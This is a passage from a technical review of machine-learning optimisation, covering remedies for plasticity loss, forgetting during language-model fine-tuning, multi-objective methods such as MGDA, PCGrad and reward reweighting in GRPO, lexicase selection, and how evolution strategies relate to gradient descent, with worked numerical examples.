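FIRE aims to even out how much a layer's weights stretch signals in different directions, while keeping the weights as close as possible to what the network has already learned. It approximates the solution by repeating a short calculation that changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. Over four rounds, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. A final rescaling adjusts the size of the signals to the width of the layer.

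Rosseau and colleagues instead apply a penalty continuously. Their optimiser, AdamO, penalises the sum of (s² − 1)² over the singular values s of each layer. It does this in a separate step so that the penalty does not distort Adam's estimates of the task gradient. The penalty can also revive dead units. It pushes the weight vectors of different units to stay perpendicular, so when the vectors of live units move, those of dead units turn too, and some dead units may start responding to inputs again.

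| Method | What it changes | When it acts | Extent or reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual backpropagation | Replaces the least-used units | Throughout training | About one unit in 512 every 200 updates |
| Shrink and perturb | Shrinks all weights and adds noise | Throughout training or when data arrive | 0.002 seconds per reset |
| DASH | Shrinks weights according to how they align with the loss gradient | When data arrive | 69 seconds per reset |
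| FIRE | Evens out the singular values of weight matrices | When data arrive | 0.06 seconds per reset |
| AdamO | Pulls singular values towards 1 | At every step | 4–5% more memory and a few per cent more time |

Han and colleagues measured the three reset times on the same image network. In one of their tests, a network trained on 10% of a dataset before receiving the rest. FIRE outperformed all the alternatives on two of three combinations of network and dataset, but DASH did better on a small vision transformer. FIRE also assumes that the old data remain available, so these tests provide little evidence about whether it prevents forgetting when those data are unavailable.

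Rosseau and colleagues tested AdamO on longer sequences, including 1,000 tasks with scrambled pixels and 20 rounds of four small arcade games, and it matched or outperformed the other methods they tried. Neither paper compares FIRE with AdamO. Han and colleagues found that a similar continuous penalty slowed learning, which is a reason to prefer occasional resets. AdamO applies its penalty in a separate step, which might avoid some of that slowdown.

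Replacing units worked less well in the newer experiments by Han and colleagues, where continual backpropagation and two related methods performed poorly on test images. Keeping units active may help a network fit new examples without helping it generalise from them. Han and colleagues used different networks and a different training recipe from Dohare and colleagues, so their result is not a failed replication.

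The success of FIRE and AdamO weakens the claim that lasting plasticity requires new randomness, since neither method adds any. But both depend on the randomness of the starting weights. If two units are exact duplicates, the difference between them corresponds to a singular value of zero. FIRE leaves this value at zero, and the gradient of AdamO's penalty is also zero there, so the units remain duplicates. Both methods can enlarge even a tiny difference, however. New randomness is therefore necessary to separate exact duplicates, but a network whose units never become exact duplicates may stay plastic without it.

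### Sudden and gradual change

Most of these experiments replace one task with an unrelated one in a single step. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) examines how much of the damage comes from this suddenness. One of its tests gives every digit image a random label, trains the network to memorise the labels, and then assigns new random ones for the next task. When the labels changed suddenly, a small network without any remedy fell from 100% training accuracy to the level of random guessing within 50 tasks.

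Liu and Mou made the change gradual by fading out each old label before fading in the new one. A number α rises from 0 to 1 during the transition. At α = 0.25, the old label has a target probability of 0.55 and each of the other nine digits has 0.05. At α = 0.5, all ten digits are equally likely, and after that the new label's probability increases. For tasks with no matching examples to blend, Liu and Mou instead trained on a mixture of old and new examples, with the share of new ones growing from 0 to 1.

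They varied the size of each change in α while keeping the tasks the same. A change of 1 is a sudden switch, and a change of 0.02 divides the transition into 50 small steps. Plasticity improved steadily as the changes became smaller, and at 0.02 accuracy stayed near perfect. With changes of 0.5, the network passed through a single halfway stage in which every digit was equally likely. This gave only part of the benefit, so a period of uninformative labels cannot explain all of it.

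The effect also appeared in a small language task. Part of T5-small, a pre-trained text model, was trained on a new cipher for each task, and its score on unseen text fell to 20% after 50 sudden changes. Gradual mixing preserved its performance about as well as the best existing remedy. On scrambled images, sudden changes reduced test accuracy by only about 10 percentage points over 100 tasks, so gradual mixing had less damage to prevent.

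Liu and Mou explain the result with a theorem about gradient descent in a slowly moving valley. If the valley shifts a little and training then reaches its new lowest point before the next shift, the parameters can follow it indefinitely. The theorem assumes that each new loss is a slightly stretched or rotated version of the old one, so an equally good solution always exists nearby, which is not guaranteed for real tasks.

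Gradual change does not always prevent plasticity loss either. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* reports it in a regression problem designed to change slowly. The simulated ant lost the ability to walk even though the floor never changed and PPO limits how far each update changes behaviour. Liu and Mou's sequences also had at most about 100 tasks, far fewer than the 2,000 ImageNet pairs. Their evidence shows that standard benchmarks exaggerate the problem for settings that change smoothly, but not that a network could keep learning in them forever.

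The experiments also show that a remedy's effectiveness depends heavily on the network. L2 regularisation kept training accuracy near perfect in an 11-million-parameter image network, but a simple network collapsed as quickly with it as without it. Recycling inactive units helped in image networks but did little for T5-small. Transformers often use smooth units that rarely die the way ReLUs do, so a method that looks for dead units has less to repair.

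### Forgetting and plasticity in language models

Han and colleagues tested whether an earlier stage of training makes later stages less effective for a language model with 100 million parameters. They first trained it on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then on a mixture of those articles and other web text. They began the second stage from the model's best version or from versions trained well past that point. Longer first-stage training led to worse results later, as expected from plasticity loss. Resetting the model completely led to even worse results, because the loss of knowledge outweighed the regained plasticity.

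Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a related effect in a larger model. They compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, before and after the same kind of instruction tuning. The version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens started out better than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, but it lost more during tuning and ended up scoring more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks.

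They attribute this to growing sensitivity. As pre-training continues, the same change to the parameters, even random noise, harms the model's existing abilities more. Near a minimum of the loss with curvature c, moving the parameters a distance d raises the loss by about cd²/2. If c goes from 1 to 4, a move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.02 instead of 0.005. Tuning is harder because the model forgets more easily, even if it can still learn the new task. In the ImageNet experiment, by contrast, the network failed at the new task itself.

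It is unclear how far this finding applies to current models. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model had roughly as many pre-training tokens per parameter as the longer-trained OLMo-1B, and its later training stages were still useful. But a version with less pre-training might have ended up better, so this does not refute the finding. Testing this would require tuning several saved versions of the same model in the same way.

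The method of tuning also affects how much a model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. When both methods reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from their original values. A common measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

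KL = Σ p log(p/q)

where q is the original probability of each output and p is its probability after tuning. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B. The original model gives A with probability 0.4, B with 0.1 and a wrong answer with 0.5. Reinforcement learning that rewards both answers equally can raise A to 0.8 and B to 0.2, for a divergence of 0.69. If all the demonstrations use B, supervised training pushes B towards 1, for a divergence of 2.30. Both models now answer correctly, but the second has moved much further from where it started.

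Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model because it trains on the model's own attempts. It can only reward answers that the model already gives, and it trains most often on the common ones. Supervised training copies whatever the demonstrations contain, even answers the model was very unlikely to give. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation on a small image-classification problem, using supervised targets that were correct but as close as possible to the original model's outputs. Training on these targets caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The reduced forgetting therefore comes from staying close to the original model, which supervised training can also do if the demonstrations are chosen well.

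## Several objectives at once, and weights that change

Fine-tuning a language model without damaging its earlier abilities means pursuing two objectives at once. They often conflict, so beyond some point, improving the model on one makes it worse on the other. The designer then has to choose a compromise, and the training method limits which compromises are available.

One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of solutions that no other solution dominates, so moving from one point on the front to another always makes some objective worse. Designers usually pick a point by scalarisation, which combines the objectives into one number. The most common form is a weighted sum:

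L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The solution with the lowest weighted sum is always on the Pareto front, because any solution that dominated it would have a lower sum.

### What a weighted sum misses

Suppose training could produce three models, with losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two tasks. None of them dominates another. If the first task has weight w, the weighted sums are 1 − w, w and 0.6. The smaller of the first two sums is never above 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the third model. Minimising the larger of the two losses does select it, because the larger loss is 1 for each of the first two models and 0.6 for the third. A weighted version of this rule, called Tchebyshev scalarisation, can reach any point on the Pareto front.

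The missing model is not always needed. A system that tossed a coin to choose between the two specialists for each request would have an average loss of 0.5 on both tasks, which is better than the missing model's 0.6. But a user who needs one answer to be both helpful and safe gains nothing from a system that is perfectly helpful half the time and perfectly safe the other half.

The gap also disappears if the losses are convex (bowl-shaped). Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, state the theorem that each point on the front can then be reached by some choice of weights. The two goals in the earlier switching example, (x − 1)² and (x + 1)², are convex. With weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second, the weighted sum is lowest at x = 2w − 1, so raising w from 0 to 1 covers the whole front from −1 to 1. A deep network's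 losses are not convex in its parameters, so the theorem does not settle whether gaps like the one between the two specialists occur in real training.

### When gradients conflict

Two gradients conflict if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which makes their dot product negative. A small step that lowers one loss as fast as possible then raises the other. For example, take a model with two parameters and the gradients

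g₁ = (4, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 1)

The two gradients have a dot product of −3, and their sum is (3, 2). A small step against the sum lowers each loss in proportion to the dot product of (3, 2) with that loss's gradient. These dot products are 14 and −1, so the first loss falls quickly while the second rises.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for a direction that lowers both. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to deep networks. It considers every weighted average αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂ and takes the shortest. For two objectives, the answer is

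α = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

with α cut off at 0 and 1. Here g₂ − g₁ is (−5, 0), so α is 5/25, or 0.2, and the direction is 0.2 × (4, 1) + 0.8 × (−1, 1) = (0, 1). The weighted averages form a line segment between the two gradients, and the shortest one is the point of the segment nearest the origin. If this point is not an endpoint, it is perpendicular to the segment and has the same dot product with both gradients, so both losses fall at the same rate.

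PCGrad, which Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, instead removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. If g₁·g₂ is negative, it replaces g₁ by

g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

In the example, g₁ becomes (4, 1) + 1.5 × (−1, 1) = (2.5, 2.5), which is perpendicular to g₂. The same operation turns g₂ into about (−0.29, 1.18). PCGrad then adds the two results. With more than two tasks, it repeats the projection for each pair in random order.

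| Rule | Direction | Change in first loss (step size 0.01) | Change in second loss (step size 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gradients | (3, 2) | −0.14 | +0.01 |
| MGDA | (0, 1) | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| PCGrad | (2.21, 3.68) | −0.125 | −0.015 |

PCGrad's vector is more than four times as long as MGDA's. If both steps were the same length, PCGrad would lower the second loss only about a third as much as MGDA would.

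MGDA and PCGrad both use weighted sums of the gradients, with weights that change at every step. In this example, MGDA used weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and PCGrad's direction equals 1.18g₁ + 2.5g₂. Both methods also stop wherever the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, since no step can then improve both losses. For (x − 1)² and (x + 1)², the gradients are opposed everywhere between −1 and 1. With small steps, a model that starts at x = 3 stops near 1, and one that starts at −3 stops near −1. Each nearly minimizes one loss and neglects the other, whereas minimizing the plain sum leads to 0 from either side. Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad can stop early like this, but they expect it to be rare in practice because noisy batches seldom produce exactly opposed gradients.

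Conflict between gradients is not in itself a problem for minimizing the plain sum of the losses, because the sum's gradient still points in the right direction for lowering the total. Yu and colleagues argue that trouble arises when one of the conflicting gradients is also much larger and the loss curves sharply. A step then improves the dominant task less, and harms the other more, than their gradients suggest. They report that PCGrad improved results in multi-task reinforcement learning by more than 30 percentage points. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) questions this explanation because PCGrad works well only if the projections are applied in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient is not always right.

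### Fixed weights as a rival

Sener and Koltun justified MGDA by arguing that a weighted sum is valid only if the tasks do not compete. The convex example shows that this claim is too strong. Two studies from 2022 also questioned whether the special methods help at all.

Xin and colleagues trained translation models from English into two languages at once. They set the weights by varying the share of French examples in training from 10% to 90%, which traced out a front of possible trade-offs between the two languages. For French and Chinese, MGDA, PCGrad and three other methods all produced models on this front, and none improved on it. In most runs, the weights these methods assigned hardly changed during training. With French and Romanian, which had only about 600,000 training examples, a fixed split of about 30 to 70 gave the best test results on both languages. These methods stayed close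 to equal weights and did clearly worse.

The special methods also need more computation, because they usually calculate a separate gradient for each task. MGDA completed 4.81 training steps per second, against 11.52 for fixed weights. A model four times as deep with fixed weights ran at 5.48 steps per second and had a better Pareto front, so it would have been better to use the extra computation for a larger model.

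Xin and colleagues suggest that poor tuning explains many of the reported gains. When they tried only three learning rates, the choice of learning rate affected the results six to seven times as much as the random seed did. A new method can therefore appear better by a statistically convincing margin merely because the learning rates tried happened to suit it.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, reached a similar result without tuning the weights. They added the losses together and used ordinary regularisation, such as dropout and a penalty on large weights. On three image datasets and a set of simulated robot tasks, no specialised method consistently did better than this plain sum. On a 40-task dataset of faces, PCGrad took about 35 times as long per pass as the plain sum. Training on 50 robot tasks took about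 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

The two groups explain their results differently. Kurin and colleagues think the special methods mainly prevent overfitting, partly because they can stop before fully minimising the total loss. Xin and colleagues think the methods find different points on the same front, which a designer could reach by changing the weights. Both explanations could be right, since the weight on a task with little data also affects how much the model overfits to it. Neither study rules out exceptions, and Kurin and colleagues say so explicitly.

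Researchers have not settled the question since. *AHA* (2025), which detects highlights in streaming video, uses fixed weights and cites this line of evidence for doing so. *AutoScale* (2025) keeps the weighted sum but uses measurements such as gradient conflict to guide the choice of weights, which could avoid a compute-intensive search. *AIM* (2025), on molecular property prediction, argues that the plain sum often fails to reach the front and trains a policy to modify the gradients. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) develops MGDA further. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) reports better results than both MGDA and equal weights on synthetic tasks with little conflict. But its fixed-weight baseline is equal weighting, so the comparison does not show whether tuned weights would do as well.

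### One model for many trade-offs

A designer who fixes the weights has to retrain the model whenever someone wants a different trade-off. An alternative is to make the weights an input. Each training step draws a random preference vector w, gives it to the model as input and scores the output with those weights. In the example with goals at 1 and −1, a model of the form x = a + bw would learn a = −1 and b = 2, which gives the best answer for every w. A user could then change the trade-off without retraining.

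The weights change constantly during this training, but the score is always the average result over all preferences. The preference vector shows which weights apply, just as the card showed which tic-tac-toe rule was in force.

The model still has to learn to use the preference, which can fail. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) tested Rewards-in-Context, a method that puts the desired trade-off into a language model's prompt. On a task that balances helpfulness against safety, it scored only 0.11 out of 1 when the preference was entirely for safety, while four methods that combine separately trained specialists all scored about 0.96. This was a single run of one such method, so it shows only that a model may not follow the preference it is given.

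### Reweighting rewards during language-model training

Other schemes keep the user's preference out of the model and change the weights during training. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that this can reach compromises that fixed weights miss. For example, suppose a parameter x between 0 and 1 gives losses of √x and √(1 − x). Both losses are 0.71 at x = 0.5, but their sum is lower at either end, so gradient descent with equal weights moves x to the nearer end. If each step instead lowers whichever loss is currently larger, x returns to 0.5 whenever it drifts away. This works only if the steps are small and the weights respond to the model's current results. If training fully optimised the model for each set of weights before changing them, x would jump from one end to the other.

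*Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) applies a similar rule to language models, with the aim of raising the worst task's reward. Its update to the weights depends on

zₖ(Jₖ − average)

where Jₖ is the model's average reward on task k, zₖ is the task's weight and the average uses the current weights. With three equally weighted tasks and success rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the values are 0.1, 0 and −0.1. The method then shifts weight from the first task to the third.

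GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several answers to the same question. It gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. With several rewards, the simplest approach, as *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes, is to add them up before computing the advantage. A correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format can then have the same total, and so get the same advantage.

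A variant called GDPO avoids this by computing a separate advantage for each reward before combining them. But it can give too much influence to a reward that the model has nearly mastered. If 15 of 16 answers have the right format, the one failure gets a format advantage of about −3.9, whereas if half the answers are correct, the correctness advantages are only 1 and −1. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains language models to judge other models' answers, found that the format reward levelled off after about 50 steps while the other rewards were still improving. Its method therefore learns the weights during training instead of fixing them.

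*SAW* (2026) calculates the weights directly from each batch. It divides the standard deviation of each reward by its mean to get the coefficient of variation, CV, and sets

wₖ = CVₖ / (sum of all the CVs)

If the model earns a 0-or-1 reward with probability p, the reward's CV is √((1 − p)/p). When 80% of answers have the right format and 20% are correct, the CVs are 0.5 and 2, so format gets a weight of 0.2 and correctness 0.8. If the format rate rises to 99% while correctness stays at 20%, the format weight drops to about 0.05. A possible drawback is that a reward the model earns only 1% of the time has a CV of nearly 10 and gets most of the weight, even if the task is too hard for the model. In a tool-use test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the format reward lagged behind. SAW helped the model learn the format faster and had essentially no effect on how it learned correctness.

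These schemes still give every token of an answer the same advantage. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) instead changes how each reward's advantage is distributed across the tokens and combines this with SAW's weights.

The first of two methods by Lu and colleagues leaves the designer's weights alone and scales the total reward. It uses hypervolume, the volume of score combinations that at least one saved version of the model matches or beats. A version that scores 0.5 and 0.4 on two objectives covers an area of 0.20, measured from zero. Another that scores 0.4 and 0.6 adds 0.08 to this area. The method multiplies the next step's rewards by

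0.5 + 1.5 tanh(added hypervolume)

which is 0.62 in this case. If the new version adds nothing, the multiplier is 0.5.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. When they used GRPO and gave accuracy the greatest weight, their method raised accuracy from 0.832 to 0.850, shortened answers from 701 to 619 tokens and raised clarity from 0.962 to 0.970. These figures are averages over the front that each run produced. Across three algorithms and three sets of weights, the method improved all three averages in four of the nine comparisons.

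The GRPO result is also hard to attribute to the multiplier. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, so multiplying all of those rewards by 0.62 leaves the advantages unchanged. Unless Lu and colleagues used a version of GRPO without this division, chance or some other detail of the setup must explain the difference. Their results with REINFORCE, which in its basic form has no such division, are better evidence. With REINFORCE, the method improved all three averages for two of the three sets of weights, though the multiplier acts much like a changing step size. Their second method changes the weights themselves, based on how the gradient for each objective contributes to overall improvement.

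### Lexicase selection

Evolutionary algorithms can also change the objective each time they choose a parent. Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector and colleagues developed for evolving computer programs, treats every test case as a separate objective and shuffles the cases anew for each parent. It keeps only the candidates with the lowest error on the first case, then narrows these to the ones with the lowest error on the second, and so on until one candidate remains. If the cases run out first, it picks at random from the candidates left.

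Consider four candidates and their errors on three cases:

| Candidate | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Average error | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1/6 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1.67 | 1/3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1.67 | 1/6 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.00 | 1/3 |

If case 1 comes first, B and C survive, and the next case decides between them. If case 2 comes first, D wins at once. If case 3 comes first, A and B tie, so B wins if case 1 is next and A wins if case 2 is next. Selection by lowest average error would choose A every time. Lexicase selection chooses D a third of the time, even though D is the worst on average, because only D solves case 2. D's descendants may keep that ability while improving on the other cases, or pass it on through recombination with B.

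Lexicase selection never chooses a dominated candidate. If A dominates B, A survives every round that B survives, and B is eliminated at the first case on which A is strictly better. But lexicase selection can also exclude candidates on the Pareto front. With losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two cases, whichever case comes first leaves only one of the specialists, so the compromise candidate is never chosen. This problem is common when errors are continuous, because exact ties are rare and the first case usually decides the outcome. The variant epsilon-lexicase selection therefore keeps every candidate within a small margin of the best on each case.

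Li Ding and Lee Spector combined lexicase selection with gradient descent in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Gradient Lexicase Selection* (2022). Their algorithm makes several copies of a network and trains each by gradient descent on a different random part of the training data. It then uses lexicase selection on individual training images to choose one copy as the parent of the next round. They report better accuracy on unseen images for several common network designs on three image-classification datasets. Only one copy survives each round, so a run with four copies discards about three quarters of its gradient updates. Part of the benefit could come from the variation among copies trained on different data rather than from the changing order of cases.

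### Evolved trade-offs and gradient refinement

Evolution and gradient descent can also train different parts of the same model. Kong and colleagues first use gradient methods to train a specialist for each objective, such as helpfulness or safety. Each specialist is a small set of parameters added to a shared language model. The researchers then freeze the specialists and evolve a population of small gating networks, which set how much each specialist contributes at every layer.

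For two objectives, the population has 20 gates. In each generation, the algorithm produces new gates by recombination and mutation, scores old and new gates on fresh prompts, and discards those that others dominate. It then fills the population by repeatedly adding the remaining gate that contributes most to the hypervolume. A user's preference determines which of the final gates to use, so changing the trade-off requires no further training.

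Kong and colleagues compared evolved and gradient-trained gates on the helpfulness and safety task. With LLaMA-2-7B as the shared model, the evolved gates reached a hypervolume of 0.807, against 0.603 for the gradient-trained gates. With Qwen2-7B, the figures were 0.888 and 0.846. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of evolution, because the gradient-trained gates come from a different method, HoE, which has its own routing design. An evolved gate that used the same mixture at every layer reached only 0.654 with LLaMA-2-7B, so a large part of the advantage with that model comes from having a separate mixture for each layer. The search for evolved gates on this task took 30 GPU-hours, compared with 10 for HoE. Only the evolved method had repeated runs in this comparison.

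Training all of a model's parameters by gradient descent did better than the evolved gates on one of three tasks. On that task, an assistant task with three objectives, training a separate model for each preference gave an average weighted score of 0.746, against 0.732 for the gates. The evolved gates scored higher on the other two tasks, and across all three they needed about half as much computation, including the training of the specialists. Reward models supplied both the training signal and most of the test scores, so some of the gains may reflect quirks of those models.

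Kong and colleagues also tried to improve the evolved gates with gradient-based reinforcement learning. Some gates improved and others got worse, which they attribute to noisy gradients and to evolution having nearly converged. But they tested this on only one task, and the mixed results may also come from how they chose each gate's new objective. They used the preference under which the gate already scored highest. With a weighted sum, this always puts all the weight on the gate's strongest objective. A gate that scored 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would then train for helpfulness alone, and nothing would stop its safety score from falling. The improvement in some gates also suggests that evolution had not yet found the best available trade-offs.

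## Gradient descent and natural selection as update rules

Kong and colleagues could not compare evolution and gradient descent fairly because of the gates they used. A fair comparison gives both methods the same network and the same fixed objective. In the simplest case, the two methods then do almost the same thing.

### Small mutations, accepted or rejected

In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) study a single network with parameters x and a loss U(x). Each step mutates the network by adding independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every parameter. The update rule accepts the mutation if it does not raise the loss. If the mutation raises the loss by ΔU, the rule accepts it with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise restores the old parameters. A larger β makes the rule stricter, and with infinite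 β it rejects every mutation that raises the loss.

One parameter is enough to see where the gradient comes from. Suppose the loss has slope s, so that a small mutation ε changes it by about sε. With s positive, the rule accepts all negative mutations, and it accepts a positive one with probability of about 1 − βsε. If it accepted everything, the average move would be zero. The rejections remove a share βsε of the positive mutations of size ε, which lowers the average move by the mean of βsε² over half of the bell curve, or βsσ²/2. With many parameters, the same reasoning gives

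average move = −(βσ²/2) ∇U(x)

This is a gradient step with learning rate βσ²/2, plus random scatter with a variance of about σ² per parameter. The Lande equation for a population's mean trait has a similar form, because its step is also a variance multiplied by a slope.

With s = 2, σ = 0.01 and β = 5, the rule accepts a mutation that raises the loss by 0.02 about 90% of the time. The average move is about 0.0005 downhill, a twentieth of a typical mutation. On a constant slope, drift and scatter both reach 0.2 after 400 steps, but after 10,000 steps drift is 5 and scatter is 1. Under the strictest rule, with infinite β, the average move is about 0.4σ downhill whatever the slope. Whitelam and colleagues compare this to gradient descent with the gradient rescaled to a fixed length.

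The derivation assumes that the same parameters always give the same loss, and that each mutation is small enough for the loss to change almost linearly across it. For finite β, βΔU must also be small. The claim that the average over many runs follows plain gradient descent also requires the average gradient over many networks to equal the gradient at the average network. This holds only if the gradient changes linearly with the parameters or the networks stay close together.

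Whitelam and colleagues tested the strict rule on a network with 90 parameters that learned to reproduce a sine wave. They compared one run of rescaled gradient descent with 1,000 independent runs of mutation and rejection from the same starting weights. Individual runs fluctuated around the gradient-descent path, but their average followed it closely, with some discrepancy in the largest weights, and the loss fell at the same rate. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs was again nearly identical to the gradient-descent network. The match got worse as the mutations got larger. Both networks are tiny, and the rule involves no mating or competition. Whitelam and colleagues note that populations of interacting networks do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

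### Evolution strategies and the smoothed objective

The original evolution strategy, which Ingo Rechenberg introduced in 1965, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better of the two, much like the strict rule. Modern evolution strategies discard all the offspring. They perturb the parameters θ at random N times, score each perturbed copy with the fitness function f, and move θ towards the perturbations that scored well:

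θ ← θ + α × (1/(Nσ)) Σᵢ f(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Each εᵢ is a list of independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and α is the step size. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, show how this follows from the identity that gave the reward gradient for tic-tac-toe, with random parameters in place of random games. The part after α is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of

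J(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)]

which is the average score of the perturbed copies. Averaging over perturbations smooths the fitness function, so J has a slope even where f jumps.

Take a fitness function of one parameter with a narrow peak at 0 and a broad one at 2:

f(x) = e^(−50x²) + 0.8e^(−(x−2)²/2)

The score is about 1.1 at the top of the narrow peak and 0.8 at the top of the broad one. Plain gradient ascent from x = −0.2 climbs the narrow peak and stops. Smoothing reduces the height of a bell-shaped bump from h to hw/√(w² + σ²), where w is the bump's width and σ is the width of the smoothing. As σ increases, the narrow bump (w = 0.1) therefore flattens much sooner than the broad one (w = 1).

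| Size of perturbations (σ) | Narrow bump after smoothing | Broad bump after smoothing | Where a search from −0.2 ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | near 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.80 | near 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.57 | near 1.9 |

At σ = 1, the smoothed objective rises all the way from −0.2 to about 1.9. An evolution strategy with enough samples and small steps therefore passes the narrow peak and settles on the broad one, even though the unperturbed score is lower there.

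Smoothing does not always change the direction of the search. It shifts a parabola up or down without moving its peak, so for a quadratic fitness function the gradient of J equals the gradient of f. Any difference between the two gradients comes from third and higher derivatives of f. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this difference vanishes in large models if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, where d is the number of parameters. The total length of a perturbation is about σ√d, so a fixed σ produces longer perturbations in a larger model.

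### What breaks the equivalence

Large mutations let a search cross a valley in one jump. If the strict accept-or-reject rule starts on top of the broad peak with mutations of standard deviation 1, about one mutation in a hundred lands high enough on the narrow peak to be accepted, and the search never returns after that. The evolution strategy with σ = 1 went the opposite way, from narrow to broad, because it follows the average of its offspring, whereas the strict rule keeps a single lucky one. Whitelam and colleagues point out that learning takes impractically long if mutations are too large.

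A population can occupy both peaks at once, and selection then favors the higher one. If half the population starts on each peak, mutations are tiny, and offspring numbers are proportional to fitness, the narrow peak's share grows from 50% to 96% in ten generations. The population's average position doesn't represent its members, because it starts in the valley between the peaks, where the score is only 0.49. But a designer could choose between peaks in much the same way without evolution, by running gradient ascent from many starting points and keeping the best result.

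With mutations of standard deviation 1, the broad peak wins instead. Offspring of parents at 0 score 0.31 on average, and offspring of parents at 2 score 0.58. Large mutations thus favour solutions that still score well after being mutated. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 experiment by Joel Lehman and colleagues with a network of nearly 167,000 parameters. Evolution strategies produced models that withstood changes to their parameters better than models from a conventional gradient estimator did. This preference comes from the smoothed objective J, however, and gradient descent can also optimise J. If f is differentiable, the average of its gradients at randomly perturbed parameters is the gradient of J.

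Recombination produces moves that neither parent's gradient points to. If fitness counts how many of two switches are set correctly, and each parent has a different one right, a child that inherits one switch from each parent can have both right. Gradient descent would find both settings anyway where fitness slopes smoothly towards them, so recombination helps mainly when each improvement is rarely found. Recombination can also destroy what the parents had. Two networks may compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, A then B in the first network and B then A in the second. A child that takes its first unit from the first network and its second unit from the second gets A twice and has no B.

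Some fitness functions have no usable gradient. A reward of 1 for any x above 1, and 0 otherwise, is flat at x = 0, so gradient ascent starting there never moves. Perturbations with σ = 1 put 16% of the copies above the threshold, which gives J a slope of 0.24. With σ = 0.1, practically none cross it and the slope is too small to detect. Reinforcement learning can also handle flat rewards by randomising actions, but in its usual form the model itself must be differentiable.

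Evolution strategies do not require a differentiable model, so Sarkar and colleagues could use them to train a small recurrent language model whose weights are all 8-bit integers. Its test loss was 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a conventional Transformer of the same depth and width trained by plain stochastic gradient descent. Their largest run scored 1,048,576 perturbations per step and took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the Transformer. Since the two models also had different architectures, the lower loss is only weak evidence about the update rules.

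### One score per trial

Evolution strategies need so many trials because each one returns a single number. A backward pass through a network gives the slope for every parameter, whereas a trial gives one score for one random direction. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, work out what this means when the reward is linear in the parameters. They consider a version that standardises the scores, replacing each with Zᵢ, its distance from the average in standard deviations:

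θ ← θ + α × (1/N) Σᵢ Zᵢ εᵢ

The expected movement along the gradient is then α, and the typical movement at right angles to it is

α√((d − 1)/N)

For a model with 7 billion parameters and 30 trials per step, the sideways part is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. The method would need about as many trials per step as the model has parameters to make the two parts equal in length.

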